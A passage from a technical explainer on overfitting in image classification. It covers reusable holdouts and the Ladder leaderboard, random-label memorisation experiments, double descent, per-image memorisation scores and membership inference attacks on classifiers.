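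Blum and Hardt showed that the vote still works even if the scores are rounded so that each is accurate only to within 1/√n, or one percentage point for 10,000 images. Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places at the time, which is much finer than that.

Other methods allow repeated use of one test set by controlling how much information each answer reveals. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best method depends largely on the number of rounds in which earlier answers shape later questions. For many rounds, the paper recommends adding random noise to every answer, scaled to the number of rounds. For a few rounds, splitting the data or using a reusable holdout can give smaller errors.

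### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the held-out images. The developer can use the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each classifier that the developer submits, it does the following:

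1. It computes the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy plus random noise, subtracts one from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
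5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

This works well against the majority-vote attack. Each random list scores about 50% on both sets, so the algorithm returns the list's training accuracy, which carries almost no information about the held-out labels. The attacker inverts lists according to their training scores, and the final vote gets about 60% on a training set of 10,000 images but 50% on the held-out set. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm reports a figure close to 50%.

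The noise is there to provide differential privacy, a property that computer scientists originally developed to protect people's records in databases. An algorithm has this property at level ε if replacing any one item in its data changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. If each held-out image has little effect on the answers, it also has little effect on the classifiers that the developer builds from them. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, proves that when a process with this property at level ε chooses a classifier, the probability that its accuracy on n held-out images differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 6 exp(−ε²n). For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.36 from Hoeffding's inequality for a classifier fixed in advance. The noise in the reported score adds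 some further error.

For Thresholdout itself, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − β, all of its answers to m queries are within τ of the true values until the budget B runs out. The number of held-out images that this takes is of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The part before the multiplication sign is what m classifiers fixed in advance would need. The rest accounts for adaptivity and depends mainly on the budget. The total number of queries can therefore be very large, as long as few of them show a large gap between training and held-out accuracy. Hardt (2015) says in *The reusable holdout* that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out images.

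If every network memorises its training images, scoring 100% on them and about 90% on held-out images, the gap exceeds the threshold on every query and each query uses up budget. The theorem also holds when any other dataset replaces the training set. A developer could therefore use a separate validation set for the comparison, though this would mean withholding more images from training.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the attributes had no relation to the labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label from two classes. An imaginary analyst chose the attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out set and was large enough in both, and combined them into a simple classifier. With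 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, accuracy on that set no longer revealed the overfitting. When the analyst could access the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate of the true one.

In another experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real pattern. Both experiments used a threshold of 4 points and normally distributed noise. These settings are looser than the proof requires, so the experiments' success does not mean that the formal guarantee covers them.

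### The Ladder

Contest organisers need less than this, because a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses a fixed step size, say one percentage point. If a new entry beats the best previous score by more than the step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

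Accuracy can rise by a whole percentage point at most 100 times between 0% and 100%, so the leaderboard changes at most about 100 times, even over a million entries. The tree of possible histories is therefore much smaller than when every entry gets its own score. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to this smaller tree. They prove that, with a suitable step size, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) for k entries. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the entrants fix every model in advance.

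The guarantee is loose at ordinary test-set sizes. For 10,000 images and 1,000 entries, with a step of 5 points, the theorem gives a maximum error of about 16 points at 95% confidence. That is hardly better than the 18.7 points for the majority-vote attack on ordinary scores. The advantage is that the maximum error grows very slowly with the number of entries, reaching only about 19 points for a million.

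In practice the Ladder can do much better. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size. Like a paired test, it uses the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best, and it publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error. They attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 labels with random lists, adapting the attack to combine only the lists that had raised the best score. The published score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest random list, while ordinary scoring strongly inflated it. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker has few successful lists to combine.

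They also reran Kaggle's photo-quality contest, with 1,785 entries, using this version of the Ladder. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so this result suggests that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest, but does not show that it would have improved this one.

The Ladder's protection weakens if one entrant opens several accounts, each with its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test images needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding randomness to the algorithm, so that the error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed error then takes between five and six times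 as many test images, rather than the eight times needed with the original Ladder.

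## What training on random labels shows about held-out accuracy

Training a network on labels unrelated to the images shows how well it can fit the training data by memorising alone. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this with several standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

### Random labels and random pixels

Zhang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes, and kept these labels fixed throughout training. About one image in ten still got its true label by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains why experimenters should leave these matches in. If every image had a wrong label, the label "truck" would mean that the image did not show a truck. A network could then use the features of trucks to help predict the labels,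 rather than relying on memorisation alone.

The five networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights each. Two were small versions of Inception, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image). One of these used batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. The third was a small version of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, which don't use convolutional filters. The table gives the results without regularisation, which covers measures against overfitting such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images.

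| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: held-out accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
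| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With random cropping, the small Inception's held-out accuracy on true labels rose to 89.31%. Every network trained on random labels had held-out accuracy near chance. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any training settings for the random labels, and fitting them took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

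On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network trained without regularisation fitted 95.20% of the random labels (about 1.2 million) and classified 0.11% of the held-out images correctly, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The same network trained on the true labels, also without regularisation, scored 99.53% on the training images and 59.80% on the held-out ones.

In other runs on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random order, used a different random order for each image, or replaced the pixels with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. They began to fit the noise images sooner than they began to fit photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of frogs do, which makes it easier to give the noise images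 different labels.

The paper also proves that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different images of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. The construction works as follows:

1. The network computes one weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that give every training image a different total. This takes d weights.
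2. Each of n hidden units has a threshold and passes on the amount by which the total exceeds it. With the images in order of their totals, there is one threshold just below each image. The first image then activates one unit, the second image two, and so on.
3. The output weights follow one at a time. The first makes the output right for the first image. The second corrects the output for the second image without affecting the first, because the first image does not activate the second unit.

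This network is in effect a lookup table. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments, ordinary training finds weights that reproduce the training labels.

### What the held-out score adds

The small Inception had the same training accuracy on true and random labels, but its held-out accuracy was 86% after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones. Of the two measures, only held-out accuracy shows which labels it learned from.

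The random training labels contained no information about the test labels, so no classifier could have been expected to beat guessing. The network's 10% accuracy on the test set shows that it learned nothing useful about the classes, but not that memorising made it worse than it would otherwise have been.

The experiment also undermines attempts to guarantee a small generalisation gap without a test set. A guarantee that depends only on the network's design, the training images and the training method must be the same for both runs. Since the gap was 90 points with random labels, the guarantee must also allow for a gap of at least 90 points with true labels, where the actual gap was 14. This applies to bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and to those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best-fitting model of a given type can match random labels.

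### Networks that memorise the same labels disagree

A memorising network still outputs a label for a new image, and this might be the label of the training image that is most similar by the network's own measure of similarity. If all networks used the same measure, those that had memorised the same labels would give the same labels to new images. Attri and Guth (2026) tested whether they do in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels and 20 on images of random pixels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

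Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy (uncertainty) of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero if all networks assign the same probabilities, and large if each gives a different label a probability near 1.

The networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either training or test images. Those trained on random labels ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On the test images, their accuracy stayed near 10%, and they became more confident as training went on while disagreeing more with one another. With random pixels, the disagreement on test images was close to that of 20 networks picking labels independently at random. With photographs it was somewhat lower, so the networks may still have treated some photographs alike. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural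 Network Memorization Dissection*, had already summarised a similar comparison as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

Measuring disagreement requires new images but not labels, so a developer might use it where labelled test images are scarce. It cannot replace the held-out score, because networks can agree on a wrong answer. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, shows that disagreement tracks how far a classifier's error exceeds the lowest achievable error, rather than the error itself. If 15% of the labels in a collection are unpredictable, good networks may agree on almost every image and still get 15% wrong.

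Attri and Guth also found that a network needs fewer passes to memorise a larger set of randomly labelled images, so memorising differs from filling in a table one entry at a time. According to a curve they fitted to their results, a network needs about 59 passes through 3,125 images to get 95% of them right, but only about 36 passes through 50,000. Part of the reason may be that each pass through a larger set includes more weight updates. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once, and they do not claim to have found the mechanism.

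### Reading the two accuracies together

Training and held-out accuracy can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The last two examples in the table are calculated rather than measured.

| Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Example | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small Inception, true labels: 100% and 86% | The network learned patterns that hold for new images. It may have memorised some labels too. |
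| High | Low | Small Inception, random labels: 100% and 10% | The network memorised, or the test images come from a different source. |
| Low | Low | Untrained network: 10% and 10% | The network has learned little. It may need more training, more weights or better labels. |
| Low | High | Perfect classifier, 20% of training labels random: 82% and 100% | The training labels are less reliable, or the training images harder, than those in the test set. |

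The gap between training and held-out accuracy is a poor measure of a network's quality, so a developer choosing between two networks should compare their held-out accuracies. An untrained network has no gap. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, the gap equals the error rate on the test images, so it gives no information beyond the held-out accuracy. On ImageNet, regularisation reduced the Inception network's gap from 40 points to 14, but the useful result was the rise in held-out accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%.

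### Partly corrupted labels and early stopping

Zhang and colleagues also varied the fraction of CIFAR-10 labels they replaced with random ones, from none to all. The networks fitted every corrupted training set perfectly, but their held-out error rose steadily towards 90% as that fraction grew. At intermediate fractions, the networks had therefore both learned from the intact labels and memorised the corrupted ones.

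Networks tend to learn patterns that many images share before they fit wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes experiments that trained a perceptron for a single pass from 100 different starting points. Some real images were consistently easy, presumably because they fit simple shared patterns, while images of random noise varied much less in difficulty. When a network learns in this order, its held-out accuracy may peak before training ends.

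In early stopping, the developer measures accuracy on a validation set after each pass through the training data and keeps the version of the network with the highest score. In the unregularised ImageNet run, held-out accuracy peaked at 63.16% before falling to 59.80%. With a penalty on large weights, it peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%. Zhang and colleagues describe these gains from early stopping as only potential, because the same images determined both the stopping point and the score. They saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10.

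If a fraction ρ of the validation labels are also random, a network with true accuracy a has an expected score of (1 − ρ)a + ρ/10 on ten classes. This score is highest when a is highest, so the best stopping point stays the same, but differences between networks shrink. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested using noisy validation scores to decide when to stop training perceptrons, with 500 validation examples. With up to 40% noise, accuracy was only a few tenths of a percentage point below that at the best stopping point. With 80% noise it was 3.8 points below, and larger validation sets narrowed the gap. At 80% noise, a one-point improvement in true accuracy raises the expected score by only 0.2 points, which is hard to detect with 500 examples.

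Large networks may not need early stopping even when many labels are random. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell 2,800 pictures of cats from 2,800 pictures of dogs, and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new pictures of cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks fitted the cars. The larger, deeper convolutional networks did best after they had fitted every car, and further training did them little harm. The results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

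Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a classifier that has fitted all the random labels can perform better than it did at any earlier point in training. They leave open how real networks reach such a state.

### Double descent

Network size can also have an uneven effect on held-out error. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. As the networks grew, held-out error first fell, then rose to a peak, then fell again. The peak came at about the size where a network was just large enough to fit all the training labels, which researchers call the interpolation threshold. On CIFAR-100, the error peaked even without added label noise, while on CIFAR-10 without noise the curve only flattened.

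The threshold also depends on how long training lasts. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Longer training increases this number, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. For a medium-sized network that can only just fit the training set, test error falls and then rises, so early stopping helps. Adding training images moves the peak in test error towards larger networks, which is why four times as many images brought no improvement for some network sizes.

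Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training set, and that fitting a few wrong labels disrupts its answers on other images. A larger network has many ways to fit the same labels, and training tends to find one that disrupts those answers less. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians have worked out the peak rigorously for simpler models such as linear regression. For deep networks, the explanation is still partly conjecture.

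Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, add evidence that the peak comes from individual networks being confidently wrong in different ways. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 100% random labels. With all labels random, the average test loss at one width near the threshold was 8.66, which corresponds to giving the correct label a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800. Averaging the predictions of eight networks trained with added noise reduced the loss to 2.30, the same as giving each class a probability of one in ten. Because the added noise also changed the training method, averaging alone may not explain the reduction. With ordinarily trained networks and 20% random labels, they had to average at least 32 networks before the rise in error between two widths near the threshold disappeared.

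Double descent may seldom matter in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that developers who stop training early should not expect to see it, and notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, improve with size. But because double descent can occur, a developer who sees held-out error rise with network size cannot assume that still larger networks will do worse.

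### When a perfect fit does no harm

A wide gap between training and held-out accuracy can be unavoidable, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If even the best possible classifier gets a fraction q of the labels wrong because they are unpredictable, any classifier with 100% training accuracy must have a gap of at least q, however much data it is trained on. For example, if q is 15%, a perfectly fitted network with 85% held-out accuracy has a 15-point gap, but no classifier could do better on new images.

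Nikolaou built an example of this with artificial data instead of images. The label depended on one feature with eight possible values, sixteen other features were irrelevant, and random label errors limited the best possible accuracy to 85%. Five methods each fitted 99.9% of the 4,096 training labels. On new data, a single decision tree was 71.9% accurate and a nearest-neighbour classifier 72.5%. Gradient boosting and a random forest, which both combine many trees, reached 78.6% and 84.5%. The fifth method returned the stored label for any input it had seen in training, and otherwise took a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the relevant feature. It was 84.9% accurate. All five had memorised the wrong labels, but those labels affected their answers to new inputs to very different degrees.

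Something similar may happen in large neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a mathematical analysis that splits the fitted function into a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which corrects the output at individual training examples and barely changes it elsewhere. The analysis covers linear models and simplified two-layer networks.

### The dispute over why

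It is still unclear why training finds a harmless fit when so many harmful ones exist. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such large networks are simple. Wilson (2025) argues instead, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that older theory already explains the results. He thinks a model that can fit anything can still do well on new data if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit. He points out that a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than today's deep networks, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly wrong labels perfectly and still does reasonably well on new images.

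Wilson relies on a bound that gives every possible classifier a weight P before training, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training images. Shorter descriptions get larger weights, so a classifier that compresses to C bits has a P of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 4,000 bits, its true error is at most about 16.7% at 95% confidence. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for an actual CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights. Memorising 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee at all. Unlike the bounds that the random-label experiment ruled out, this one distinguishes between the two cases.

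Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, reply that this explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a theorem links it to a small generalisation gap for any data. In the newer accounts, an individual model is simple if it is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. Which models have short descriptions depends on the chosen code, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models. They acknowledge compression bounds like Wilson's, but note that these are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

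One of Zhang and colleagues' own results supports this doubt. They fitted MNIST exactly with a simple linear method that picks the solution with the smallest weights. Preprocessing the images raised the size of the weights, which was supposed to indicate complexity, from about 220 to 390, but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap but don't endorse any of them. The world itself may be simple, people may collect and label data in ways that produce simple patterns, or the preference for simplicity may only suit certain subjects.

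The two sides disagree more about what would count as an explanation than about the mathematics. Wilson's bound can certify a particular network after training, but it does not explain why such compressible networks can classify photographs of frogs and trucks. A developer can measure the network's accuracy on a test set without settling this question.

### The limits of artificial labels

Training on random labels shows how much a network can memorise when no pattern links the images to their labels, but not how much it memorises when the labels are correct and shared patterns can account for most of them. Artificial errors also differ from many real ones. Someone who labels photographs is more likely to mistake a wolf for a husky than for an unrelated object, and a network may learn such a consistent mistake as a pattern instead of memorising each case. If the test labels contain the same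 mistake, held-out accuracy will not reveal it.

The usual experiments also omit data augmentation, the practice of training on cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of each image. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that nearly all practical image classifiers use it, so experiments without it give an incomplete picture of memorisation.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's true labels while also training an extra output layer to predict a random label for each image. This layer did not influence the rest of the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The network's internal values therefore contained enough detail to tell individual training images apart, but this does not prove that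 the classifier used that detail to classify the images.

Becker and colleagues then penalised the network for making the random labels predictable. Held-out accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on ImageNet, but a similar penalty lowered it on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorising helps when there are too few examples to show what the images in a class have in common. In line with this, when they trained on only a small part of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping.

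## Experiments that measure memorisation image by image

A network trained on randomly labelled images can beat guessing on them only by memorising them. If the labels are true, it may classify a training image correctly because it memorised that image or because it learned from the others, and training accuracy does not distinguish the two. Researchers test for memorisation by training again without the image and checking whether the network still classifies it correctly.

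### The memorisation score

Vitaly Feldman turned this idea into a formula in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The memorisation score of training image i is

Pr[network labels i correctly, trained with i] − Pr[network labels i correctly, trained without i].

These are probabilities because training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same images can give different answers.

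Suppose a developer trains 100 networks on all of CIFAR-10's training images and another 100 on the same images minus one unusual photo of a bright red frog taken from below. If 98 of the first hundred classify that photo as a frog but only 23 of the second hundred do, the photo's memorisation score is the difference, 0.98 − 0.23 = 0.75. For an ordinary green frog, all 100 networks trained with the image and 99 of 100 trained without it might answer correctly, giving a score of 0.01. For a frog mislabelled "truck", 97 of 100 networks trained with the image and 1 of 100 trained without it might answer "truck", giving a score of 0.96. The red frog and the mislabelled frog both score high, although only the red frog's label helps networks classify new images.

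### Training on random subsets

Computing scores this way is far too slow for a whole collection because each image needs its own set of networks trained without it. Estimating each score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 networks per image, or five million networks for 50,000 images.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation by leaving out many images at once. They trained thousands of networks, each on a new random 70% of the training set. For each image, they took the share of correct answers among the networks that had trained on it and subtracted the share among those that had not.

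They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, with each image in the training subsets of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600. They could therefore use the same networks to score each of the 1.28 million images, with a standard error of at most about 0.024. For CIFAR-100 and MNIST, they trained 4,000 networks each.

Training each network on 70% of the images is a compromise. Larger subsets would come closer to Feldman's definition but leave fewer networks trained without a given image. On CIFAR-100, held-out accuracy was 72.3% with the subsets and about 76% with the full training set. Networks trained on less data depend more on each image, so the estimated scores are probably somewhat higher than the true ones.

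### How much of ImageNet is memorised

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 0 were clear, typical examples of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang then removed every image that scored at least 0.3, about 410,000 images, and trained new networks on the rest. Held-out accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. If the high-scoring images had been mostly mistakes, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

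The difference is only 0.8 points, from five training runs. Removing the memorised images also removes everything else a network could have learned from them, so the experiment shows that the images are useful for training, but not that their usefulness comes from being memorised.

### The long-tail theory

Feldman's long-tail theory explains why memorising might help. The photographs in a class fall into a few common types and a great many rare ones. Each rare type has very few images, but together the rare types make up a substantial share of the class. Many types will therefore appear only once in a training set. The training data doesn't show whether an unusual image is the only example of a rare type or a labelling mistake, so a training method that memorises the useful examples has to memorise the mistakes as well.

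Suppose that a source has 10,000 rare types, each making up one image in 50,000, so that together they account for 20% of images. In a training set of 50,000 images, the probability that a given type appears exactly once is

50,000 × (1/50,000) × (1 − 1/50,000)⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 37%.

About 3,700 types will have a single example, and about 7.4% of new images will belong to those types. A network that ignored one-off examples could only guess the labels of these images, while one that memorised them could get many right. If the same 20% consisted of 100 types, each would have about 100 training examples, and ignoring one-off images would barely reduce accuracy.

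Feldman proved that not memorising significantly increases a classifier's error on new images when the data follow a typical long-tailed distribution and there are fewer training images than types. The proof assumes that the types are so distinct that a classifier cannot do well on one without having seen an example of it. Types of real photographs may be less distinct. For example, a network that has seen many green frogs may recognise a red one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof that one-off examples must be memorised, but states that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

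### Test images that depend on one training image

If the theory is right, correctly classifying some test images should depend heavily on a single training image of the same rare type. Feldman and Zhang looked for such pairs using the networks they had already trained. They defined the influence of a training image on a test image as the probability that a network classifies the test image correctly when the training image is included, minus the probability when it is left out. If 80% of the networks trained on a particular image of a red frog recognise another red frog in the test set, compared with 50% of the other networks, the influence is 0.3.

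They counted pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the 50,000. Of these test images, 1,298 depended on just one training image, as the theory predicts. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, involving 8.9% of its test images. MNIST, which has little variety and about 6,000 training examples of each digit, had only 35 pairs.

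On CIFAR-100 they also removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Held-out accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Some of these pairs result from flaws in the collections. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-copies or came from the same series of photographs, so memorising the training picture's label gave the classifier the answer for the test picture. (The next section covers such copies.) But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar-looking things in unrelated photographs.

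The pairs include few of the images the networks memorised, at most 1,641 of about 410,000 on ImageNet. Most of the others may have no counterpart among only 50,000 test images, and a mislabelled image is unlikely to help with any. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, also notes that not every memorised image significantly affects a test image.

### Keeping the images but suppressing the memorising

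Becker and colleagues' random-label heads, the extra output layers introduced in the previous section, allow an experiment that keeps every image in the training set. With 100,000 different random labels on ImageNet, a guess would almost never be right.

Becker and colleagues added a penalty to suppress memorisation. The penalty grows as the head assigns higher probability to each image's random label, but it changes only the layers below the head. Training therefore makes the head better at detecting details that identify individual images, while making the lower layers discard those details.

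The penalty raised held-out accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Training accuracy fell on ImageNet and stayed the same on CIFAR-100. When the experimenters reshuffled the random labels after every pass, so that no head could learn them, the gain on ImageNet disappeared. The ImageNet experiment used a vision transformer, and the CIFAR-100 experiment used a different kind of network. But the penalty also made a vision transformer worse on CIFAR-100, so the dataset seems to matter more than the network's design.

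Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of examples. A network that cannot memorise loses little except oddities and mistakes if it has enough examples. With too few, the features that the training images share may be accidents of the sample, and a new image may resemble one training image more than it resembles the supposed pattern.

Their other results mostly fit this account. When they trained with a strong penalty on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80. A network can fit wrong labels only by memorising them, and the penalty substantially improved held-out accuracy when they added wrong labels to the ordinary ImageNet training set. The penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without copies of training images in the test set, so those copies explain part of the loss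 on CIFAR-100.

The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet does not show that ImageNet networks would be better off without memorising, and it does not contradict the long-tail theory. The penalty acted on the last of the network's twelve blocks of layers, and heads attached to blocks 2 to 6 then predicted the random labels better than before. Some of the memorising had moved to earlier layers. When the experimenters penalised all twelve blocks, heads throughout the network predicted the random labels less accurately, but held-out accuracy did not improve. They suggest that early layers may need to extract details of individual images even when this does not lead to memorising.

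### Guessing whether an image was in the training set

A membership inference test estimates whether a given image was in a classifier's training set. Privacy researchers study these tests because membership can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a classifier on scans of patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. A successful test also shows that the classifier has kept some trace of the image.

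The simplest test guesses "member" whenever the classifier labels the image correctly. If half of the images are members, this is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − held-out accuracy) / 2.

For a classifier with 100% training accuracy and 90% held-out accuracy, that is 55%, barely better than tossing a coin.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, compared this rule with one that guesses "member" when the loss is below a threshold. The loss also reflects the classifier's confidence, which tends to be higher for images it has trained on. For a large network trained on about half of ImageNet without data augmentation, the first rule was right 76% of the time and the loss rule 90%. When the network had trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies, the figures fell to 65% and 68%.

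The same paper used a network's confidence to detect whether its developer had trained it on ImageNet's validation images. A network trained on those images should be more confident on them than on the official test images. The check compares the distribution of confidence values on the two sets, so it works even though the test labels are secret. It clearly detected the leak when the training data included ten of the 50 validation images per class. With five per class, the evidence was too weak for the researchers to claim a leak, so a developer could probably train on a tenth of the validation set without being detected.

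### Why average success misleads

A membership test that is right 60% of the time may still be unable to identify any training image with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this for the loss rule, which classifies images with low loss as training images. The rule was right about 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% held-out accuracy. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely to be training images, only 48% were. The rule did well only at recognising images that weren't in the training set, because an image with a very high loss was almost certainly not a training image.

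They therefore proposed counting how many members a test finds while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. Guessing at random would find 0.1% of members at that setting. They also designed a stronger test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many networks similar to the target on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them have trained on the image in question.
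2. The attacker records each network's confidence in the correct label, after rescaling it, and fits one bell curve to the networks that trained on the image and another to those that did not.
3. The attacker checks which curve better fits the target classifier's confidence, and guesses "member" if the first fits much better.

The attack is close to Feldman and Zhang's experiment, but it uses the model's confidence instead of whether its answer is right. Each image has its own pair of curves, so the attack doesn't count an image as memorised just because it is easy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of the training-set members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.2% and 7.4% for the best earlier attacks.

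Carlini and colleagues also found that higher held-out accuracy does not always make members of the training set harder to identify. At low false-positive rates, members were easier to identify in their CIFAR-10 networks, which had 90% held-out accuracy, than in their ImageNet networks, which had 65%.

### Current success rates

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) found that the attack is much less successful against classifiers trained with more precautions against overfitting. They trained 256 networks for each set-up and attacked each in turn. The table gives results for the version of the attack that worked best on their standard CIFAR networks.

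| Images | Training method | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 99.9% | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | More measures against overfitting | 98.8% | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same, starting from an ImageNet network | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 96.8% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | More measures against overfitting | 79.8% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
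| CIFAR-100 | Same, starting from an ImageNet network | 92.7% | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
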